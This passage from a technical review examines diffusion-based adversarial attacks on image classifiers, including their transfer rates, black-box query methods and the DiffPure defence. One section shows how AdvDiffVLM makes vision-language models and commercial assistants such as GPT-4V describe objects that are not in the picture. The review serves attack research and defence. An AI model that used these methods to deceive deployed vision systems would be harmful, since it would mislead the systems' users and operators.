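| No attack | Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Photographs | – | 19.5% | 6.3% (ViT-B) |
| DiffAttack | Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Photographs | – | 69.0% | 51.2% (ViT-B) |
| No attack | *NatADiff*, 2025 | Photographs | 2.9% | 7.6% | 10.9% (ViT-H) |
| DiffAttack | *NatADiff*, 2025 | Photographs | 52.5% | 47.1% | 28.4% (ViT-H) |
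| ACA | *NatADiff*, 2025 | Photographs | 52.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% (ViT-H) |
| NatADiff, random target | *NatADiff*, 2025 | None | 56.5% | 60.1% | 36.8% (ViT-H) |
| NatADiff, similar target | *NatADiff*, 2025 | None | 72.1% | 68.3% | 45.3% (ViT-H) |
| DiffAttack | Shaar and colleagues, March 2026 | Photographs | 51.0% | 47.0% | 29.4% (ViT-B) |
| LTA | Shaar and colleagues, March 2026 | Photographs | 96.3% | 82.9% | 71.3% (ViT-B) |

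Using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer to other classifiers. Targeted AdvDiff fooled ResNet-152, a deeper version of its own surrogate, less often than AutoAttack did, even though AutoAttack only changes pixels within a fixed limit. The untargeted version fooled all three classifiers far more often.

Other attacks transfer better than targeted AdvDiff, perhaps because targeted AdvDiff's push fades once the surrogate predicts the wrong label, whereas an untargeted push continues. An image that only just fools the surrogate may not fool another classifier whose boundary lies slightly further out. This explanation is likelier than the one suggested by Dai and colleagues, that the other attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which nearly all classifiers share. Targeted AdvDiff also follows a cross-entropy gradient, with the wrong label in place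 of the correct one.

The figures in the four DiffAttack rows differ by more than the gaps between many rival attacks. Part of the difference comes from how often the classifier was wrong before any attack. Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, smaller than Inception-v3 normally takes, and it mislabelled 19.5% of them before any attack, compared with 7.6% in the NatADiff test. Subtracting these baselines leaves gains of 49.5 and 39.5 points, respectively. Dai and colleagues ran DiffAttack on generated pictures instead of photographs, which may explain their lower figures. Comparing attacks within one paper is therefore safer than comparing them across papers.

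Dai and colleagues' main comparison also has no error rates for unattacked images, which makes it hard to tell how many errors the attacks caused. BEiT, another transformer, probably mislabelled many of the generated pictures regardless of the attack, since even AutoAttack has a 45.3% success rate on it, compared with only 9.3% on ViT-B. Targeted AdvDiff's 78.8% on BEiT therefore probably overstates how well the attack transfers. AutoAttack's low rate on ViT-B suggests a low baseline for that model, so at least some of AdvDiff's 17.8% there is probably real transfer.

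### Pixel noise that suits one kind of network

A common explanation is that pixel attacks produce fine patterns to which only networks like the surrogate respond, while changes made through a diffusion model are broader and affect more kinds of network. Chen and colleagues give results for ten other classifiers that support this. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack fooled them 60.8% of the time on average, hardly more than the 59.1% of S²I-FGSM, a pixel attack designed to transfer. The averages hide a clear split:

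| Target model | Type | S²I-FGSM | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Convolutional | 90.8% | 75.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 93.4% | 77.1% |
| ConvNeXt | Newer convolutional | 55.9% | 59.0% |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 36.1% | 51.2% |
| DeiT-B | Transformer | 34.1% | 50.5% |

The pixel attack is better against older convolutional networks, which resemble ResNet-50, and DiffAttack is better against transformers.

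Chen and colleagues tested a pixel-only version of DiffAttack, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and it fooled the other classifiers 25.5% of the time. DiffAttack without its cross-attention loss fooled them 33.5% of the time, even though it fooled the surrogate less often. The classifiers mislabelled 10.6% of the untouched photographs, so the pixel-only attack added about 15 percentage points to their error rate, and the attack through the diffusion model added about 23.

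That pixel version was basic, however. MI-FGSM reached 39.4% from the same surrogate, and another pixel attack, PI-FGSM, reached 41.6%. Both beat the full DiffAttack's 34.6%, but their FIDs were much worse, at 80.5 and 92.5 compared with 62.3. Using a diffusion model is thus one of several ways to make an attack fit its surrogate less closely, and it damages the picture less than some of the others.

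### The diffusion model as a second surrogate

Attackers often improve transfer by attacking several surrogate classifiers at once, because a change that fools two different networks is more likely to fool a third. Chen and colleagues argue that DiffAttack does something similar with only one surrogate. Stable Diffusion can also recognise objects to some extent, and DiffAttack's cross-attention loss is meant to "deceive" it along with the surrogate.

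This loss contributed little in DiffAttack's ablation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average error rate of the other classifiers was 30.0% with neither a prompt nor the loss, 33.5% with the prompt, and 34.6% with both. The loss accounts for 1.1 of the 24 points by which the full attack exceeds the baseline. It may help more with other surrogates, since DiffAttack transferred worst from Inception-v3 in the main tests. The prompt helped more than the loss, although removing the prompt from HAM had no clear effect on transfer.

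Adding a real second classifier works much better than the cross-attention loss. Chen and colleagues removed that loss and attacked VGG-19 together with a second network, then compared this version with the original DiffAttack on classifiers that neither had used.

| Surrogates | Error rate with both surrogates | Original DiffAttack, VGG-19 only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 59.9% |
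| VGG-19 and Swin-B (transformer) | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| VGG-19 and Mixer-L (neither convolutional nor transformer) | 65.9% | 61.8% |

Replacing the loss with an attack on CLIP raised the rate only from 61.8% to 62.7%. So the diffusion model may work as a surrogate in a weak sense, comparable to CLIP in this test, but not as a substitute for another trained classifier. With ResNet-50 and ViT-B as joint surrogates, the diffusion attack and S²I-FGSM transferred about equally well (76.0% and 76.1%), and the diffusion attack again had the better FID (63.6 compared with 79.6).

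Chen and colleagues also tried naming the surrogate's five most likely classes in the prompt and shifting attention from the first name to the other four. This lowered the other classifiers' error rate from 34.6% to 30.9%. They think pushing the image towards particular wrong classes narrows the search too much.

### Mistakes that classifiers share

*NatADiff*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, builds on another explanation. Separately trained classifiers often mislabel the same ordinary photographs. A network can learn to recognise an object from its usual surroundings, and many objects appear in the same surroundings across different training sets. If most pictures of sharks show the sea, several classifiers may fail on a shark lying on sand.

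ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, contains similar cases. ResNet-50 mistakes a school bus beside snowbanks for a snowplow, a snail with a dark shadow for a cockroach, and a power switch for a pay phone. *NatADiff* maps the gradient that adversarial guidance would follow for these photographs. The gradient is concentrated on the bus and the snow in the first, the snail and its shadow in the second, and the switch in the third.

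An attack that adds such misleading features should transfer, because the other classifiers already rely on them. In the earlier two-dimensional example, such errors lie on the line and fool both classifiers. NatADiff is designed to generate them.

### How NatADiff guides an image towards two classes

Suppose the picture should show a burger and the attacker wants the label "banana". The diffusion model makes three noise predictions at each step, with a blank prompt, with the prompt "burger", and with the prompt "banana and burger". Let $v_y$ be the difference between the "burger" prediction and the blank one, and $v_{\text{both}}$ the difference between the "banana and burger" prediction and the blank one. NatADiff combines them as

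$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{\text{both}}$$

The scales $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the guidance, and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that guidance comes from the joint prompt. At $\mu = 0$ this is ordinary classifier-free guidance towards a burger. The paper calls the technique adversarial boundary guidance because it should move the picture towards the boundary between the two classes.

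The surrogate's gradient comes next. NatADiff decodes the current estimate of the finished picture, makes several transformed copies, and averages the surrogate's raw scores for them. It then takes the gradient $g$ of the log-probability of "banana" and adjusts the noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon \leftarrow \hat\epsilon - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

NatADiff divides the gradient by its length, which keeps only its direction. Unlike AdvDiff's targeted push, NatADiff's push doesn't weaken as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target class. NatADiff leaves the push out during the noisiest part of the process and starts it at step 700 of 1,000.

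All this interference can pull the picture away from anything the diffusion model would normally produce. NatADiff therefore uses time-travel sampling, an existing technique that repeats some of the denoising steps. After moving from $x_t$ to the cleaner $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds noise again,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

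and denoises from there once more. Each repeat lets the diffusion model correct part of the damage while most of the picture stays as it was.

If the classifier doesn't label the finished image "banana", NatADiff can restart with higher values of $\mu$ and $s$. With 200 sampling steps and any restarts, an image takes about 103 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

NatADiff can choose the wrong class at random or choose one similar to the correct class. To find a similar class, it converts every class name into a vector with CLIP's text encoder, then picks the wrong class whose vector is closest in direction to the correct class's vector. The paper calls this version untargeted, but it still aims at one chosen label.

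The joint prompt has a weakness, because "banana and burger" describes a scene with two objects rather than a burger that looks a little like a banana. With $\mu$ between 0.3 and 0.5, some pictures contained both objects, and in others the wrong class replaced the correct one entirely. The tests use 0.2, at which the researchers found neither problem when they inspected images by hand. They also found that the best value differed between pairs of classes, and the pseudocode lets $\mu$ rise after a failed attempt, so some of the hardest images may have been made with $\mu$ above 0.2.

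### How well NatADiff transfers

The published averages include the surrogate, which every attack fools easily. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, images from NatADiff's similar-target version fooled the other eight classifiers 64.3% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the random-target version, 49.6% for ACA and 41.6% for DiffAttack. The claim in *NatADiff* that its transfer is vastly superior in all experiments holds only for the similar-target version. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ACA slightly outperformed the random-target version, 50.3% to 49.8%.

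The random-target version fooled the other classifiers most often, about 70% of the time, when its images were made with ViT-H. That result is misleading because, according to the paper, visible defects in the images inflated the success rate. The images also had a worse FID than those made with ResNet-50 (88.0 compared with 66.5).

Ablations with ResNet-50 and random targets show which parts of the method matter. These averages also leave out the surrogate.

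| Version | Error rate of the other eight classifiers |
|---|---|
| Standard ($\mu = 0.2$, transformed copies) | 51.8% |
| Without transformed copies | 42.4% |
| $\mu = 0$ | 46.7% |
| $\mu = 0.5$ | 65.9% |

At the standard setting, boundary guidance adds about 5 points, and averaging over transformed copies adds about 9. Boundary guidance helps much more at $\mu = 0.5$, but some pictures made at that setting show the wrong class or both classes. Every good classifier should label a picture that really shows a banana as "banana", so in these tables, pictures whose actual class has changed look the same as excellent transfer.

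The similar-target version is harder to check. According to the paper, this version can produce subtle confusions, such as between dog breeds. Ordinary people may be unable to tell whether a picture made from the names of two related breeds still shows the right breed.

### Changing the surrogate

If the surrogate's gradient causes the errors, images made with a surrogate similar to the target model should fool the target more often than images made with a very different one. *NatADiff* gives results for three surrogates, which can test this. The table shows how often ResNet-152 was wrong on images made with each.

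| Attack | Made with ResNet-50 | Made with Inception-v3 | Made with ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.2% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Natural Color Fool | 37.3% | 23.1% | 14.8% |
| DiffAttack | 52.5% | 23.7% | 17.2% |
| ACA | 52.7% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, random target | 32.1% | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| NatADiff, random target | 56.5% | 49.4% | 68.4% |
| NatADiff, similar target | 72.1% | 65.7% | 65.3% |

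As expected, DiffAttack fools ResNet-152 more than twice as often with images made against ResNet-50 as with images made against either of the other networks. But AdvDiff-style guidance does no better when its images are made against ResNet-50 than when they are made against a large transformer, so most of its 32% to 35% success rate probably isn't due to transfer. Its images come from Stable Diffusion, and in the VENOM tests ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% of that model's unattacked pictures. The NatADiff results table gives a baseline of 2.9% for ResNet-152, but that was measured on photographs.

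The same correction would apply to NatADiff. If about a third of its images would have fooled ResNet-152 anyway, guidance from ResNet-50 adds roughly 20 to 25 points for the random-target version and around 40 for the similar-target version. ACA starts from photographs and rebuilds them accurately, so there is less to subtract, and it gains nearly 50 points. By this estimate, ACA transfers at least as well as random-target NatADiff, though it changes the pictures drastically.

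ACA's success depends little on the surrogate either. That could mean it finds mistakes common to all classifiers, or that almost any large change to the noisy code confuses them. A simple control would change each value of the code by a random amount within ACA's limit. For NatADiff, the equivalent control would keep the joint prompt and the time-travel sampling but set $s$ to zero. If images from these controls fooled the other classifiers nearly as often as the original attacks do, the surrogate would hardly matter.

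### Do the images resemble natural errors?

NatADiff's images should resemble ImageNet-A if they reproduce the mistakes that classifiers make on real photographs. The paper tests this with FID.

| Images | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 94.7 |
| AdvDiff-style guidance, random target | 92.4 |
| NatADiff, random target | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 95.9 |
| ACA | 77.9 |
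| DiffAttack | 76.8 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the random-target version is much closer to ImageNet-A than plain guidance is, which supports part of the claim. But the version that transfers best is no closer than unmodified photographs, and DiffAttack, which doesn't try to imitate natural errors, is the closest. So closeness to ImageNet-A on this measure doesn't predict transfer.

DiffAttack and ACA must have moved their images closer to ImageNet-A, perhaps partly by degrading them. *NatADiff* instead attributes their good scores to the source photographs, which it says already have a low FID to ImageNet-A, but its own table gives those photographs a high FID of 94.7.

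Targeted transfer results also suggest that shared mistakes, where another classifier gives the same wrong label as the surrogate, matter less for DiffAttack. The targeted version that reached 61.4% on VGG-19 made the other classifiers output the chosen label only 0.1% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. The pixel attacks in the same tests did little better, at 0.6% or less. Other classifiers often get the label wrong, but they rarely choose the surrogate's wrong label. Untargeted transfer rates don't show this because they count any wrong answer.

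Some evidence suggests that changes to the background help these images fool other classifiers. In Chen and colleagues' trial with masks, restoring the original background lowered the other classifiers' error rate from 34.6% to between 23.5% and 26.7%. But a mask also makes the total change smaller, which could lower transfer by itself.

### Larger changes

Suppose some feature of a picture starts at 0. The surrogate switches to a new label when the feature reaches 1.0, a second classifier switches at 1.3, and people see a different object from 1.5. A change to 1.05 fools only the surrogate, and a change to 1.4 fools both classifiers. At 1.6 both still give the new label, but it is now correct. Larger changes therefore transfer better, until they change the picture's true label.

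DiffAttack's ablations are consistent with this explanation. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing the structure safeguards raised the other classifiers' error rate from 61.8% to 74.5% and worsened the FID to 96.2. A combination of three pixel attacks reached an error rate of 73.8% with an FID of 104.5. Without the safeguards, then, the diffusion attack damaged the images almost as much as the combined pixel attack did, and transferred about equally well.

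Comparing attacks at their default settings doesn't separate how much each attack changes a picture from how well it transfers for a given amount of change. It would be more informative to run each attack at several strengths and plot transfer against LPIPS, or against how often people notice the change.

### Is it the denoiser or the autoencoder?

DiffAttack's pixel-only ablation removes the denoiser and the autoencoder together, so it can't show which one helps transfer. LTA uses only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compresses a photograph $x$ to a code $z$, then adjusts the code for 150 steps to minimise

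$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \ell\big(f(t_k(\mathcal{D}(z))),\, y\big) \;+\; 10\cdot \operatorname*{mean}_i\, \max\!\big(|\mathcal{D}(z)_i - x_i| - \tfrac{16}{255},\ 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder, $f$ is the surrogate, $\ell$ is its loss on the correct label $y$, and each $t_k$ randomly resizes and crops the decoded picture. The second term penalises changes of more than 16 out of 255 in a colour value, but doesn't forbid them. Every ten steps, LTA also slightly blurs the change to the code.

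With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA fooled the other eight classifiers 88.7% of the time, compared with 45.9% for DiffAttack and 81.3% for P2FA, a strong pixel attack from 2025. P2FA was slightly better on all four convolutional networks, so LTA's lead over it comes entirely from the four transformers. On ViT-B, for example, LTA succeeded 71.3% of the time and P2FA 39.4%. DiffAttack had the same advantage on transformers over S²I-FGSM, which suggests that changing the compressed code helps against unfamiliar architectures with or without a denoiser afterwards.

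Shaar and colleagues checked that the autoencoder alone doesn't cause the errors. Compressing and rebuilding the photographs without an attack gave an average error rate of 10.2%. Optimising the compressed code, with no random resizing, penalty or blurring, raised the error rate to 96.8%. Both averages include the surrogate. Strong transfer evidently doesn't require the denoiser.

The LTA paper attributes the attack's success to broad, smooth changes. In an analysis of 100 images, LTA's changes contained relatively less fine detail than those of any other attack measured. But if smoothness were the main cause, more blurring should improve transfer. In the paper's ablation, adding only the periodic blur to plain code optimisation lowered average transfer success from 96.8% to 82.0%. The blur also roughly halved the mean squared change to the pixels, so the size of the change seems to matter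 at least as much as its smoothness.

LTA fooled ViT-B even more often, 93.7% of the time, when it used VGG-16 as the surrogate. Shaar and colleagues think this is because VGG-16's simpler features are more widely shared. That should help pixel attacks too, but the pixel attack P2FA casts doubt on it. Its success on ViT-B fell from 39.4% to 15.2% when it switched from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. Another possible explanation is that LTA changes pictures more when it uses VGG-16.

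LTA's nominal limit of 16 also makes its change look smaller than it is. The paper reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 22.26 decibels, where

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change}}\right)$$

This corresponds to a typical change of about 20 per colour value. A pixel attack that changes no colour value by more than 16 has a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB, so LTA exceeds this limit on many images. Rebuilding a photograph without an attack already changes its colour values by about 13, which leaves little room for the attack.

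In a small study, eight participants judged whether single images were original or modified. They called 91.5% of the untouched photographs original, compared with 57.0% of the DiffAttack images, 19.0% of the LTA images and 11.5% of the P2FA images. DiffAttack is much harder for people to detect than LTA, but it transfers about half as often.

The denoiser may keep images natural while reducing transfer, but the two attacks differ in too many other ways to be sure. LTA takes 150 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, and DiffAttack takes 30 with a rate of 0.01, so each value in LTA's code could change by up to about 50 times as much if both codes have the same scale. A direct test would run one attack with and without the denoising steps, using the same losses and surrogate, and adjust the strength until people noticed the changes equally often.

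## What can an attacker do when the target returns only answers?

In the black-box setting, the target model may return a probability for every label, or only the most likely label. An attacker who can't query it at all has to craft examples on surrogate models and rely on them to transfer to the target. Published diffusion attacks cover all three cases.

Probabilities help because they show progress before the label changes. If an edit lowers the probability of "mushroom" from 0.91 to 0.88, the attacker knows to continue in that direction. If the target returns only a label, the answer is "mushroom" both times and the attacker learns very little.

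Researchers call the target model's output probabilities "scores" and attacks that use them "score-based". Diffusion models also have a "score", but it is the gradient of the log-probability of noised images and does not depend on the target.

### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* moves older query attacks from pixels to the latent code. Like DiffAttack, its method inverts a photograph through 5 of 20 steps. It then alternates denoising steps with rounds of queries. Let $S(z)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to the likeliest wrong label when it sees the picture decoded from code $z$. The strongest of six versions, Latent-ZOsignSGD, tries $q$ random directions $u_k$ and computes

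$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big[S(z+\eta u_k) - S(z)\big]\,u_k$$

where $\eta$ is a small step. Directions that raise $S$ count positively and those that lower it count negatively, so $\hat g$ is a rough estimate of the gradient. The attack moves each value of the code according to the sign of $\hat g$, by at most 0.1 per round. There is one round on the starting code and one after each of the five denoising steps. At 60 queries per round, an image therefore needs at most 360.

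The gradient estimate is very rough. With 60 queries, the attack makes two updates per round, so each update relies on about 30 directions. For a code of 3,136 values, the size that DiffAttack uses, the estimate's correlation with the true gradient would typically be only about 0.1. This is evidently enough, probably because small advantages add up over thousands of values. A version that changes one value at a time did far worse, leaving the target models with an average accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 21.3% for Latent-ZOsignSGD.

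These averages cover eleven ImageNet classifiers, which scored 89.4% on the untouched photographs. Doubling the limit to 720 queries lowered their accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6, close to the photographs' 57.8. The best surrogate-based attack in the comparison, the checkpointing version of APA, lowered accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. APA sends no queries, so this result mainly shows how useful the target's answers are. With 360 queries, the new attack fooled the classifiers less often than APA but still had a lower FID.

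Alternating queries with denoising mostly saves time. Spending all 360 queries on the starting code left ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy, compared with 21.8% for the alternating attack, and took 39.8 seconds per image instead of 6.4. Letting the starting code change by 0.15 instead of 0.1 closed the accuracy gap without harming the FID. But each query on the starting code still requires running all the remaining denoising steps, while a query on a later code only requires decoding it.

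### Using the answers to change the prompt

The same paper also uses the target's answers to guide the diffusion model. One extra query per step finds the likeliest wrong label $y'$. The attack then adds a term to $\tilde\epsilon$, the usual classifier-free prediction for the correct class:

$$\hat\epsilon = \tilde\epsilon + s\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid y') - \epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big]$$

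The added term steers the image towards the wrong class, using only what the diffusion model has learned about that class. With $s = 2.5$ and a limit of about 720 queries, average accuracy fell from 12.1% to 6.1%, but the FID rose to 67.4.

This kind of guidance could easily produce flipped labels. If $y'$ is "zebra", the diffusion model is partly instructed to draw a zebra, and the paper acknowledges that features of the competing class can appear. However, one ablation suggests that guidance alone doesn't often produce a convincing example of the wrong class at $s = 1.5$. With no changes to the code, ResNet-50 still classified 85.2% of the pictures correctly, and that figure should have been much lower if such flips were common. The ablation doesn't cover $s = 2.5$, and a change to the code could add to the effect.

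A gentler version searches for a small change to the numbers that represent the original prompt. It lowered accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raised the FID by only 0.7, but needed up to 665 queries per image. Latent-ZOsignSGD did better when it used a similar number of queries to search the code alone. Three of the other five versions did better when they used the extra queries on the prompt rather than the code.

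### When the target returns only a label

When the target returns only labels, a common attack starts from a picture that the target already gets wrong and moves it towards the original photograph, keeping it just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) does this with pixels, and Latent-HSJA does it with a latent code. In tests against ResNet-50, Latent-HSJA became less effective with more queries, as the classifier's accuracy rose from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200. Extra queries bring the picture closer to the original, but also so close to the boundary that rounding the colours when saving the file often restores the correct label.

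AdvDiffEdit, the attack in *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, searches for suitable noise instead. It only needs to know whether the label has changed:

1. Compress the photograph and add random noise up to strength $t$, a fraction of the full noising process.
2. Estimate the finished picture from a single noise prediction, decode it and query the target. Try up to 50 noise samples, stopping at the first that changes the label.
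3. Adjust that noise at random, keeping a change only if the label stays wrong and the picture gets closer to the original.
4. Denoise fully and query the target again.
5. If the correct label has returned, start another pass from the new picture with a weaker edit. If step 2 found no suitable noise, try a stronger edit.

Stronger noise is more likely to change the label but preserves less of the photograph. With weak noise, the quick estimate in step 2 should also be closer to the finished picture, so denoising is less likely to undo the attack. The method therefore weakens the edit after finding one that changes the label.

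Weak edits rarely succeed, though. The attack starts at a strength of $t = 0.3$, and when capped there it fooled the target only 5.4% of the time. Raising the cap to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 increased the success rate to 30.7%, 72.4% and 93.7%. Under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the photograph has a weight of about 0.77 in the noised mixture at 0.3, but only about 0.40 at 0.6. Most successful edits therefore replace a good deal of the original's detail, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of them as subtle.

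An attacker can't tell from the target's answer whether an edit has changed the animal in the picture. The paper relies on FID, LPIPS and sample images to show that its edits look natural. If one random edit in twenty changed the label, an attacker making 50 tries would find such an edit 92% of the time. A fair control would therefore apply equally strong random edits and ask people what the edited pictures show.

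The table compares these attacks on ResNet-50. Boundary Attack is an older pixel method that also follows the boundary.

| Attack | Target returns | Queries per image | ResNet-50 wrong | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | Probabilities | Up to 360 | 79.2% | 59.6 | 0.108 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD | Probabilities | Up to 720 | 89.7% | 59.6 | – |
| Latent-HSJA | Label | 360 | 62.1% | 67.5 | – |
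| Latent-HSJA | Label | 7,200 | 54.8% | 60.9 | – |
| AdvDiffEdit | Changed or not | About 1,000 | 96.8% | 68.2 | 0.144 |
| HSJA | Label | 5,000 | 92.0% | 115.0 | 0.043 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 20,000 | 93.0% | 126.0 | 0.052 |

The last three rows come from the AdvDiffEdit paper and the others from the paper on probabilities, so small differences in FID between the two groups mean little. Within the last three rows, the pixel attacks stay much closer to the original by LPIPS but have far worse FID, apparently because of the grain visible in the sample images.

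AdvDiffEdit's images also fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.7% for DiffAttack and about 8% for the pixel attacks. The two diffusion attacks transfer about equally well even though DiffAttack follows a surrogate's gradient and AdvDiffEdit only selects among random edits. This supports the suspicion that large diffusion edits confuse many classifiers, whichever one the attacker used to make them.

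### JAD: training a generator in advance

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, try to reduce the number of queries by doing most of the work beforehand. Their attack, JAD, starts from pixel attacks on two surrogates, the convolutional network VGG-16 and a vision transformer. It extracts a map from each surrogate showing which parts of a picture matter most to it, and combines the two into a joint map $A^T$. A latent diffusion model then trains on the attacked images, with an extra loss

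$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = 1 - \frac{\langle A^G, A^T\rangle}{\lVert A^G\rVert_2\,\lVert A^T\rVert_2}$$

which is lowest when the model's own attention map $A^G$ has the same pattern as the joint map. Other losses concentrate the changes in those regions and discourage them elsewhere. The idea is that regions important to two very different networks will probably matter to an unknown third one.

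Unlike the other attacks here, JAD is norm-bounded, because it limits every colour change to 16/255. Li and colleagues say that it generates an image in one pass, but they also describe it querying the target. In the text, JAD produces several candidates at each denoising step and keeps the one that does best against the target, but in the pseudocode, surrogates guide the search and the target only checks the result.

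Li and colleagues report that JAD fooled ResNet-50 every time on ImageNet pictures, with an average of 3.3 queries and a median of one. RayS, a label-only pixel attack, succeeded 97.6% of the time and averaged 244 queries. JAD's median of one means that the first image sent fooled the target for at least half the pictures, so those successes come from transfer.

JAD's figures need independent confirmation. Its success rate against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 is 99.8% in the main results but 92.9% in an ablation that appears to use the same settings. In a separate transfer test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, all six of JAD's rates are multiples of 1/38 (97.37% is 37/38, for example), which suggests a sample of about 38 images. The evaluation measures success and query counts but not image quality.

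Li and colleagues also tried using attention maps during the attack, but left them out because the success rate sometimes fell when the maps came from a different kind of network than the target. This counts against the idea that different networks share sensitive regions, though the maps may still help during training.

### AdvDiffVLM: misleading a model that describes pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question, and answers in ordinary text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (Guo, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvDiffVLM, an attack that tries to make such models describe something that isn't in the picture. It never queries the target while making an image.

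The attacker writes a false description, such as "a kid is doing a skateboard trick", and Stable Diffusion turns it into a target image $x_{\text{tar}}$. AdvDiffVLM then adds noise to the real photograph, up to a fifth of the full process, and denoises it. At each step it changes the diffusion model's score (here the gradient of log-probability, not the target's output) so that the picture becomes more like $x_{\text{tar}}$ to a CLIP image encoder $\phi$:

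$$\text{score} = -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\cos\big(\phi(x_t),\,\phi(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

The paper's formula has a minus sign before the second term, which would push the picture away from the target image. The pseudocode has the correct sign there but reverses the sign of the noise prediction. The experiments presumably used the signs shown here.

AdvDiffVLM combines the gradients of four CLIP encoders and gives less weight to those whose similarity is changing fastest. At each step it also mixes patches of the original photograph back in, choosing important regions more often, so that the changes don't collect in one place. It runs ten passes, feeding the result of each into the next, so the changes can build up well beyond what one short denoising run would produce.

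An attack counts as successful if the model's answer mentions the main object of the false description. Guo and colleagues report that AdvDiffVLM succeeded against four open models at rates of 91.2% on LLaVA, 66.7% on BLIP-2, 58.6% on MiniGPT-4 and 43.8% on Img2LLM. LLaVA has its own CLIP image encoder, which may help explain why it was the easiest to mislead. The strongest pixel attack, SIA-CWA, did worse on all four, but only slightly on LLaVA (89.5%). AdvDiffVLM's images had an LPIPS of 0.29 and an FID of 107.4, compared with 0.33 and 125.3 for SIA-CWA. That LPIPS is still a visible change, larger than the values usually reported for DiffAttack.

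### Tests on commercial systems

Guo and colleagues also tested four commercial services, using 100 photographs and 100 false descriptions. Without an attack, none of the services described the false object. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Service | AdvDiffVLM | SIA-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 37% | 35% |
| Gemini (Google) | 17% | 12% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 26% | 25% |
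| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 58% | 50% |

The tests show that images made using only public encoders could mislead commercial products. They don't clearly show that a diffusion model makes the attack more effective, because the differences were one to eight images out of 100. AdvDiffVLM has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 139 seconds per image compared with 732 for SIA-CWA. The companies have since released newer models, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

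The query attacks have weaker evidence on this point. The researchers tested them against image classifiers on their own computers, withholding either the gradients or everything except the label. A commercial service may limit how many pictures a user can send, and its operator might notice 1,000 slightly different versions of one photograph. AdvDiffVLM avoids that problem, but an attacker using it gets no feedback from the service until they submit the finished image. None of these papers reports a case of misuse, and the AdvDiffEdit paper presents its method as a tool for testing systems that return only a decision.

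## Do purification and other defences stop these images?

A purifier alters every picture before classification to remove whatever an attacker may have added. The best-known purifier, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, as the attacks do. It stops many unrestricted adversarial examples but misses a large share, and attackers who take it into account succeed more often. Adversarial training, the main alternative, protects mostly against the kind of change included in the training.

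### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start from a diffusion model trained on ordinary images. For an incoming picture $x_a$, DiffPure does the following:

1. Mix the picture with random noise up to a chosen step $t^*$, using the same shortcut as in training.
2. Denoise from step $t^*$ to a finished picture, adding a little fresh noise on the way, and pass the result to the classifier.

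This requires no retraining, and the defender doesn't need to know which attack to expect.

The main choice is how much noise to add, $t^*$. Too little leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the object. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues added noise up to step 150 of 1,000, or 15% of the full process. On CIFAR-10 they used between 7.5% and 12.5%. The best level depended on the attack. StAdv needed the most noise; it bends the picture slightly instead of changing its colours.

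Purification also causes mistakes. ResNet-50 correctly classified 67.8% of unattacked ImageNet photographs after DiffPure purified them. This defended model's accuracy was 40.9% under AutoAttack limited to 4/255, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison scored 37.9%.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of clean and attacked images after noising to step $t$. The first theorem states that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, never grows as the noise increases:

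$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0$$

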